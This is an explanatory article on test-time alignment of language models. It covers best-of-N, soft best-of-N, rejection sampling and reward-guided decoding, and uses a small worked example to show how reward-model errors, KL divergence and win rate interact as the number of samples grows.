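# Test-time alignment by reward over sampled responses, and the use of pessimism in choosing among them

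## What is test-time alignment, and how does it differ from fine-tuning?

Test-time alignment, also called inference-time alignment in much of the literature, improves a language model's responses by using extra computation when the model answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. "Alignment" here means only bringing the output closer to what people want, whether that is a correct proof, a useful summary or a polite refusal. In the most common form, a program samples several responses to one prompt, uses a second model to score them, and returns the response with the highest score.

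A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so test-time alignment can sample several and choose among them. The model generates text in tokens, fragments about a word long, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For a given prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and each response is a draw from it. The subscript stands for *reference model*, the unchanged model that supplies the samples. If one response in twenty is excellent, a single draw will probably miss, but fifty draws will include at least one excellent response with a probability of 92%. Test-time alignment then has to identify an excellent response among the fifty.

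### Where the scores come from

That job falls to a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. The team, at OpenAI, showed hired labellers a post with two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. They took a language model that could already summarise, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to make this quantity small:

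$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one summary scores a point higher than another, the formula predicts that a labeller would prefer it about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every summary of a post doesn't change the predictions. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. For mathematics and code, the score can instead estimate whether an answer is correct (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026).

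The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality people actually want, but whoever selects among responses cannot see it. Stiennon and colleagues compared reward models' scores with human judgements of summaries. On news summaries, which were outside its training data, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, although human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to a good summary raised a smaller model's score in about two cases out of three.

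Flaws like these do limited harm when the task is to compare two ordinary summaries, but they matter more when a program picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

### Sample, score, select

Best-of-N is the simplest selection rule. It draws $N$ responses independently from the reference model, computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the response with the highest reward. It requires no training and uses only the samples, not their probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-N as using the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective".

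Other rules keep the first two steps and change the last. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes a common pipeline in which each sampled response gets a weight that rises with its proxy reward. The program then either picks the response with the highest weight or draws one at random according to the weights. Some of these rules are pessimistic, meaning they are less likely to choose a response whose high score is doubtful.

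Test-time alignment also includes methods that intervene before a response is complete. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) lists searches that apply a reward token by token and others that accept or reject one segment at a time. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes methods that use the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart instead of a separate reward model. Selection among complete responses is the oldest and simplest form of test-time alignment, and the one with the most theoretical work.

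### What fine-tuning does instead

Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights. The fine-tuning method most similar to best-of-N is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can use the same reward model. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more probable. This repeats many times, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward model because it trains the language model to predict a collection of good responses, token by token.

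RLHF produces a new model that generates every later response, whereas best-of-N chooses one response and leaves the model unchanged. Most of the practical differences between them follow from this.

Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days, but afterwards each summary needed only one generation. Best-of-N avoids this training but has to generate and score $N$ responses for every query, so a service that answers a million questions a day with best-of-16 generates sixteen million responses a day. Each additional sample also improves the result less than the one before, which is why *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* treats the choice of $N$ as a trade-off between reward and compute. Both methods also need the reward model, whose training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Best-of-N is therefore better suited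 to a small number of valuable queries, and fine-tuning to a large number of low-value ones.

A second difference is the access each method requires. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a supplier willing to train them. Best-of-N requires only the ability to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Hsu and colleagues give this as a main reason for interest in the method, since many people can use the strongest models only through a commercial interface. Some methods also need the probability of each sampled response, which some interfaces may not provide. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Frauen, 2026) shows how to estimate the value of best-of-N from logged data when only the samples are available.

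A fine-tuned model is static, as *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) puts it, because its preferences are in the weights and changing them requires new training. With selection, the operator can swap the reward model and leave everything else in place, so the same language model could serve children with one reward model and lawyers with another.

Selection can only return what the reference model produces, a limitation that no reward model can fix. If excellent responses turn up once in a million draws, best-of-64 will almost never return one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of sampling methods and proposes inserting a few extra tokens during generation to push the model towards better candidates.

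### How best-of-N came into use

Best-of-N entered this literature mainly as a way to compare scoring methods. Stiennon and colleagues, whom papers on the subject usually cite for it, picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries according to a given metric, then asked people to judge the quality of the winner. They called best-of-N a simple but inefficient way to optimise, and noted that it depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the scale does not change which summary wins. Their reward models held up better in this test than ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. They also found that, at equal average proxy reward, people judged the output of best-of-N and of reinforcement learning to be of similar quality.

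A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the method in a working system. It trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, first by imitating human demonstrations, and then compared using a reward model to select among sampled answers with using it for reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 from the largest imitation model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer 58% of the time, and combining the two methods brought little improvement over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sampling 64 answers uses much more computation at answering time, and it lets the system visit many websites and judge what it found with hindsight. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from the imitation model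 and answers picked by selection, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning. For a given computing budget, they found it efficient to use a moderate number of samples: four for a model of 760 million parameters, 16 for one of 13 billion, and 64 for one of 175 billion.

By 2025 the same idea was common among coding agents, systems that edit software on their own. These were usually tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether a repair works. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% without extra test-time computation and a "high compute" score of 82%. According to the trade publication R&D World, the system reached the higher score by making several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose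 from the rest. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a rise from 60.6% to 66.4% when a trained critic chose among five attempts, with the agent's own model unchanged.

OpenAI named a product feature "Best-of-N". In June 2025, its coding agent Codex began offering several simultaneous responses, according to the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. The user chooses among them. Selection was still manual in July 2026, according to *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026), which described a limit of four attempts.

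A reward model may still pick poorly. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applied best-of-8 to whole runs of two AI agents on four benchmarks. For the smaller agent, choosing a run at random succeeded 33.1% of the time, the same rate as choosing with WildReward-8B, an existing reward model. A second reward model, ThinkPRM-7B, did worse, at 30.9%, while a perfect judge would have reached 45.4%. For the larger agent, the rates were 54.7% at random, 54.8% with WildReward-8B, 52.2% with ThinkPRM-7B and 67.5% with a perfect judge. The samples contained successful runs that these reward models did not pick, although the paper's own scoring method did raise success rates.

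Best-of-N is still used to test reward models, which was its first use. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) ranks 16 responses per prompt to see whether a scoring method finds the good ones, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does the same with eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Developers of frontier models also use algorithms like Best-of-N widely in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025).

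The distinction between selection and fine-tuning is therefore not sharp, and some methods deliberately combine the two. Nakano and colleagues had already proposed training a model to perform well after selection, and Hsu and colleagues survey the work that followed. Gui and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the reference model on responses picked by best-of-N, so that a single sample resembles the best of many. Amini and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal more directly by minimising the distance between the model's distribution and the best-of-N distribution, and Sessa and colleagues (2025) do this with a different measure of distance, for robustness. Balashankar and colleagues (2024) transform the reward to make training more stable. A model trained to imitate best-of-N needs to generate only one sample per response, but the reward is again built into its weights, so changing the reward requires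 retraining.

### Learning to choose or learning to answer

In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) determine whether a fixed amount of training data is better used to teach a model to answer or to teach a reward model to choose. They work in a toy setting where prompts and responses are strings of bits, and a target function fixes the correct response, which is $T$ bits long. The first learner uses supervised fine-tuning: it receives $n$ correct responses and fits a next-bit predictor to them. The second receives $n$ responses from an untouched base model, each marked right or wrong, fits a reward model to the marks, and answers by best-of-N. Both search the same family of functions, the first directly and the second through the rewards those functions define.

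Which method does better depends on whether the task is *realizable*, meaning that the target function belongs to the family and the demonstrations are exactly its outputs. If it is, fine-tuning does better. Its shortfall from a perfect score shrinks in proportion to $\log(T)/n$, so increasing the response length $T$ adds little to it. For best-of-N, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $T$ when the mark depends only on the last bit, and Somerstep and colleagues prove that for some families no choice of $N$ avoids this. When the mark covers the whole response, the shortfall for best-of-N also grows only with $\log(T)$.

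If the target lies outside the family, the result can reverse. In some cases, fine-tuning scores zero however much data it gets, even though the family contains a function that would score perfectly. This happens because the predictor always continues from the correct earlier bits during training but from its own when it answers, so one early mistake puts it in a position it never saw. Best-of-N avoids this collapse, and with enough data its score approaches a level that depends on how well the best available reward function separates right responses from wrong ones.

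In a middle case, the target belongs to the family, but the demonstrations vary in form while still earning the maximum score. For some finite families of $|\mathcal{F}|$ functions, fine-tuning on fewer than $T\log|\mathcal{F}|/2$ demonstrations then has at least a one-in-four chance of scoring only one half. The corresponding guarantee for best-of-N does not contain $T$.

All the guarantees for best-of-N assume that the base model gives a correct response with probability at least $\alpha$ on every prompt. In the realizable case, the theory sets $N$ so that the chance of drawing no correct response falls to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 1000$, that takes about 66 samples.

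It is hard to say how much of this carries over to real models. The results on fine-tuning's failures show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common, and the comparison does not include RLHF. The study grew out of a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on school mathematics problems, in which selecting responses with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the training set grew. Somerstep and colleagues take this as a hint that even a model with 175 billion parameters could not fit the task perfectly, but they also observe that the collapse they proved possible did not seem to occur there. They advise fine-tuning when the model class is rich enough to contain the answer and selection when it is not. They expect fine-tuning to gain as models become more expressive, especially on tasks with long responses.

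### A worked example

We can compare selection rules by hand using a made-up example in which the reference model has only four possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mediocre | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, good | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, excellent | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D, overrated | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model is exactly right about A, B and C, but as wrong as it can be about D. D could be, for example, a fluent, confident answer whose references do not exist. A selection rule can use the proxy rewards, and possibly the probabilities, but never the last column.

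Huang and colleagues supply the quantities for judging how well a rule does. The first is *regret*. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of responses from a policy $\pi$, a policy being any way of producing responses. Choose a good policy $\pi^*$ as the standard of comparison. The regret of a rule $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

The comparison policy $\pi^*$ always gives C, so $J(\pi^*) = 0.8$. A single draw from the reference model has an average reward of $0.50 \times 0.2 + 0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.09 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.372$. Its regret is $0.8 - 0.372 = 0.428$, which a selection rule is meant to reduce.

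The quality of the reward model enters as its *mean squared error* under the reference model:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ the true one. Only D contributes, with $0.01 \times (1.0 - 0.0)^2 = 0.01$. That is a small number for a reward model that ranks the worst response first. The average runs over what the reference model usually produces, and D is rare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the sharpest measure of error, but it is the most common one in the theory, and ordinary reward-model training can bring it down.

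Finally, the *coverage coefficient* measures how much probability the reference model gives to the responses that the good policy would produce:

$$C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A large coefficient means little coverage, unlike $\alpha$ in the bit-string study, where larger is better. For a policy that always gives the same response, the coefficient is one divided by that response's probability under the reference model, which is also the average number of draws needed to get it. The coefficient is 2.5 for always giving B, 11.1 for always giving C, and 100 for always giving D. The reference model compared with itself has a coefficient of 1.

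By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's error on a policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, the square root of coverage times squared error. For the policy that always gives D, this limit is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1$, which equals the actual error on D. For the policy that always gives C, the limit is 0.33, although the actual error is zero. The reward model can therefore have a small average error and still have a large error on responses the reference model rarely produces.

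Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can get around this entirely. Take any rule, and any coefficient $C^*$ from 16 up to the largest that the reference model allows. There is then some combination of true reward and reward model, with squared error $\varepsilon^2$, and some good policy with a coefficient of at most $C^*$, for which the rule's regret is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$. With a coefficient of 16 and an error of 0.01, that comes to 0.1, however many samples the rule draws. (The 11.1 of response C falls just below the range of the theorem.)

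Changing the true rewards in the last column of the table shows the difficulty. Suppose that D's true reward is 1.0, as the reward model predicts, but that the model gives C 0.8 when its true reward is 0.467. The squared error is $0.09 \times 0.333^2$, again 0.01. Every selection rule behaves exactly as before, because the probabilities and proxy rewards haven't changed. But D is now the best response available, and C is slightly worse than B. A rule that returns D therefore gets a true reward of 1.0, compared with 0 in the first case.

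## How does picking among samples change what the model says?

Drawing sixteen responses and keeping one gives every response a new probability, so the model and the selection rule together form a new policy whose distribution we can write down. Whether D is the best response or the worst, it matters only as often as the rule returns it. The reference model produces D once in a hundred draws, but best-of-16 returns it about once in seven.

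### The best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N returns A, the lowest-scoring response, only if all $N$ draws are A, which has probability $0.5^N$. It returns A or B only if every draw is one of those two, which has probability $0.9^N$, and subtracting gives the probability of B alone. In general, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

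$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula. In the worked example at $N = 16$, the formula gives A a probability of about 0, B 0.185, C 0.666 and D 0.149.

Best-of-N can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of $N$. It can only return a response that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing $y$ at least once in $N$ attempts is at most $N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. D's probability rises by a factor of 14.9, close to this limit, because best-of-N returns D whenever it is drawn. C's probability rises by a factor of 7.4, and B's falls by more than half. The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is therefore also at most $N$, and in this example it is 7.2.

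### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In the example, it is 1.59 nats for best-of-16. Since $e^{1.59} \approx 4.9$, the responses best-of-16 returns are typically about five times as likely as they were under the reference model. Researchers prefer a small divergence because it suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities. But the measure uses only probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a move towards C from a move towards D.

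For years, papers on best-of-N, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, gave its KL divergence as exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. At $N = 16$, this is 1.84 nats, more than the 1.59 we just calculated. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. They showed that it isn't exact with an even simpler case, a model with two equally likely responses. No policy can be more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, away from that model, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ rises.

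To see why, picture the responses as segments of a line from 0 to 1, in order of score, each as long as its probability. A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.9, C from 0.9 to 0.99 and D the rest. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a random point on the line and reading off its segment, and best-of-N picks $N$ points and keeps the rightmost. That rightmost point has density $Nv^{N-1}$ at position $v$, and its divergence from a uniformly random point is

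$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\big(N v^{N-1}\big)\, dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

But the output shows only which segment the point fell in, not where in the segment it was. Discarding detail cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the actual response distributions is at most this value.

The formula is almost exact when no response has a probability above $\delta$ and $N^2\delta$ is far below 1, because the samples will then rarely include the same response twice. If the top-scoring response is likely to appear many times among the $N$ draws, the formula can overestimate the divergence by any amount. Beirami and colleagues found such overestimates with Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on prompts that leave little room for variety. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true divergence at about 20 samples. Published comparisons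 that used the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-N drifts and made the method look slightly worse than it is.

### Win rate

The win rate measures what the policy gains by drifting from the reference model. A judge compares one response from each, and the win rate is the probability that it judges the policy's response better. Ties count as half, so the reference model scores 0.5 against itself. In the analysis by Beirami and colleagues, the judge is the same reward used to select the response.

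They prove that the win rate of best-of-N is at most $N/(N+1)$. Without ties, the $N$ draws used for selection and the opponent's single draw are equally likely to be the best, since all are independent draws from the same model. The opponent therefore wins with probability $1/(N+1)$. Ties can only lower the win rate. On the line from 0 to 1, a tie means that both points fell in the same segment. The selected point is the rightmost of $N$, so it would be ahead more than half the time, but a tie counts as only half a win.

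In the example, best-of-16 has a win rate of 0.907, below the bound of 0.941. If the judge used true reward, the win rate would be 0.768, because D would lose to every response but itself.

The returns from drawing more samples diminish quickly. Going from 16 samples to 64 raises the maximum win rate from 94.1% to 98.5%, while the bound on the divergence rises from 1.84 to 3.17 nats.

A different rule, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, keeps drawing until a response reaches a set score, then returns that response. If a draw passes with probability $w$, the rule needs $1/w$ draws on average, its divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and its win rate is $1 - w/2$. Its win rate is higher than that of best-of-N at the same average number of draws, but lower at the same divergence. For example, with a threshold that one draw in sixteen passes, its win rate is 96.9%, compared with 94.1%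 for best-of-16, but its divergence is 2.77 nats. If we lower the threshold until its divergence matches best-of-16's 1.84 nats, its win rate falls to 92.0%.

### The best trade between reward and drift

Instead of choosing a procedure and measuring its drift, we can set a price for drift and ask which policy does best. Let $\beta$ be the price in reward of one nat of divergence, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

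RLHF usually pursues the same objective by training. To solve it, define the distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

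The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is smallest when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so the optimum is $\pi_\beta$. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward, then rescales. As $\beta$ decreases, the optimum shifts from nearly matching the reference model to putting nearly all the probability on the highest-reward responses.

At $\beta = 0.2$, this exponential rule gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.108, 0.386, 0.389 and 0.118. The objective is 0.507, compared with 0.456 for best-of-16 and 0.382 for the reference model. But best-of-16 drifts further from the reference model than is worthwhile at this $\beta$, so a fairer comparison uses a lower value. At $\beta = 0.125$, the exponential rule reaches an average proxy reward of 0.781 at a divergence of 1.56 nats. Best-of-16 is close to this optimum, with a slightly lower reward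 of 0.774 at a slightly higher divergence of 1.59 nats. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-N nearly optimal in their own small examples, and cite a proof by Yang and colleagues (2024) that its trade-off between reward and divergence becomes optimal in the limit.

### What exact sampling costs

No one can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws a response $y$ from the reference model and accepts it with probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}/M$, where $M$ is at least as large as $e^{r/\beta}$ for any response. If it rejects, it draws again. The chance of drawing and then accepting $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so accepted responses follow $\pi_\beta$ exactly. (Many papers also use "rejection sampling" as a name for best-of-N, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*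 (2023) points out, but the two procedures are different.)

The average number of draws is $M/Z$. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that if $M$ is as small as possible, the acceptance rate is the average of $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. In the example, $M = e^5 \approx 148$ and $Z \approx 12.6$, so it takes about 12 draws on average.

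The number of draws can be far larger when high scores are rarer. Suppose rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$ and nearly every response scores close to 0. Then $Z$ is close to 1, and the number of draws is about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, that is 148 draws at $\beta = 0.2$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. Huang and colleagues object to the KL penalty partly for this reason. With the chi-squared penalty they use instead, the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to $R_{\max}/\beta$.

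### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance and accepts an approximation. It draws $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the reference model, then returns $y_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ falls to zero, this becomes best-of-N, and as $\beta$ grows, it becomes a single draw from the reference model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula as the way of choosing from the $N$ samples that maximises expected proxy reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy, or randomness, of the choice.

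The name comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which works out the distribution of the returned response:

$$\pi_{N,\beta}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\frac{1}{N}\big(e^{r(y)/\beta} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{r(y_i)/\beta}\big)}\right].$$

The denominator is an average over $N$ samples, one of which is $y$. As $N$ grows, the effect of $y$ shrinks and the average converges to $Z$, which gives the exponential rule in the limit. *Q-Probe* (2024) had already proved this limit for the same kind of random choice, using a learned score.

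| | Reference model | Best-of-16 | Soft best-of-16, β = 0.2 | Exponential rule, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mediocre | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.108 |
| B, good | 0.400 | 0.185 | 0.443 | 0.386 |
| C, excellent | 0.090 | 0.666 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| D, overrated | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.074 | 0.118 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.382 | 0.774 | 0.603 | 0.643 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

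With 16 samples, soft best-of-N is already fairly close to its limit. D lags furthest behind, because the samples usually don't include it.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining divergence, from the exponential rule to soft best-of-N, shrinks at least in proportion to $1/N$, and that no faster rate holds in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/N$. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats whatever the reward therefore takes about 370 samples at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 55,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The number of samples grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, as it does for rejection sampling. These figures cover the worst case. For the example, a sharper version of the bound, which uses the actual spread of $e^{r/\beta}$, guarantees 0.1 nats with only 24 samples.

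Soft best-of-N gives the operator finer control than best-of-N, whose only setting is a whole number of samples. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* recommends a small $\beta$ when the reward model is trusted to be accurate and a larger one otherwise. But the same $\beta$ applies to every response, and the exponential rule depends only on the score, so at any setting it multiplies D's probability by more than any other response's.

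### Selecting tokens and blocks

All of these rules choose among complete responses, which is inefficient when responses are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows this in a simplified model where a response is $m$ independent symbols and its reward is the average of their scores, each between 0 and 1. The averages of long strings cluster tightly around the mean, so beating the mean by $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $e^{2m\epsilon^2}$ samples or more. For 100 symbols and a gain of 0.2, that is about 3,000 complete responses. If each symbol scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, drawing every symbol twice and keeping the better one raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75 with only 200 symbol draws. As the paper acknowledges, real text doesn't fit this model well, because words depend on one another and rewards rarely add up like this. Selecting at every symbol also requires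 computing a reward at every symbol.

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, does this with language-model tokens. At each step it takes the $k$ tokens that the model considers most likely, adds each one to the text so far, and has a reward model score the result. It then ranks the tokens by

$$\text{LM}(v \mid x) + w\, r([x, v]),$$

where the first term is the language model's own score for token $v$ after text $x$, and $w$ sets the weight of the reward. The greedy version takes the highest total. A random version draws a token with probability proportional to an exponential of the total, which is the exponential rule applied one token at a time.

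Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, tested the greedy version on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. It raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated its responses as good or better in 64.33% of comparisons. In a test with a smaller model and $k = 10$, generation took only 1.9 times as long. The 19.56% is less impressive than it looks, because the reward model that guided the search also measured the result. Even that reward began to fall when $w$ was too large, possibly because the search favoured short-term gains over the response as a whole, as Khanov and colleagues suggest. Researchers still use ARGS as a baseline, for instance in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*.

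The short-term problem arises because the score of an unfinished response may be a poor guide to how it will end. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate prefix scorer to predict the average reward the finished response would get if the reference model wrote the rest. The scorer can be used to adjust token probabilities directly or to choose among blocks of tokens. In the block version, the model writes $K$ continuations of a fixed number of tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats from there. When the block is as long as the response, this method is the same as best-of-N.

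Choosing among blocks instead of whole responses can greatly reduce the sampling needed. When the reward was the length of the response, six candidates per block matched the reward and divergence of best-of-50. Users also wait only for the first block before text appears. The prefix scorer worked on other, larger models without retraining. For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, the block version improved considerably on the reference model but did not match best-of-N. It also fell short of best-of-N on summarization. The scorer may be the weak point, since it picked the response that people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores it was trained to predict. Shorter blocks also generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and divergence.

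Selecting more often also lets the policy drift further. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of blockwise selection is at most the best-of-N bound multiplied by the expected number of blocks. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) aims to raise the lowest of several rewards. In one of its experiments, choosing among four candidates every 16 tokens gave better results than best-of-16 on whole responses of 256 tokens. This takes up to 16 selections per response, so the bound on the divergence is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The actual drift may be much smaller, but Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 because policies above that showed significant signs of overfitting to the reward.

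## Why can more samples make the chosen response worse?

Drawing more samples makes best-of-N more likely to include an excellent response, but also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. Depending on the kind of errors the reward model makes, true reward can keep rising with $N$, level off or fall.

### The optimiser's curse

Random noise is the mildest kind of error in a reward model's scores. Suppose three responses all have a true quality of zero, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest score also picks the highest error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. When an organisation estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the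 highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate.

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. The largest of $N$ independent standard normal errors averages 1.77 at $N = 16$, 2.51 at $N = 100$ and 3.24 at $N = 1{,}000$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that this average is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ and approaches that value as $N$ grows. The overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart, and this pattern remains in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation figures.

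The curse makes the winner's score too high, but it doesn't by itself make the winner worse. Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)},$$

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A higher score therefore always means a higher average true reward. If quality and error both have mean zero and standard deviation one, exactly half of any rise in proxy reward is real. Best-of-100 then has an average proxy reward of 3.55 and a true reward of 1.77, and best-of-1,000 has 4.58 and 2.29. The gap widens, but true reward keeps rising.

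To avoid the disappointment, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pull noisier estimates harder. If the expected value is the same for every response, the adjustment can change which response best-of-N returns only when some scores are noisier than others, because equally noisy scores keep their order.

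### Overrated rare responses

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses and has to extrapolate to very different ones, so its scores for those are usually less reliable. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, although this stops being true beyond some length. Such extreme answers rarely appear among the samples when $N$ is small, but they do when $N$ is large, and best-of-N then picks them because of their high scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model can therefore be accurate on the reference model's typical responses but inaccurate on those that best-of-N typically returns.

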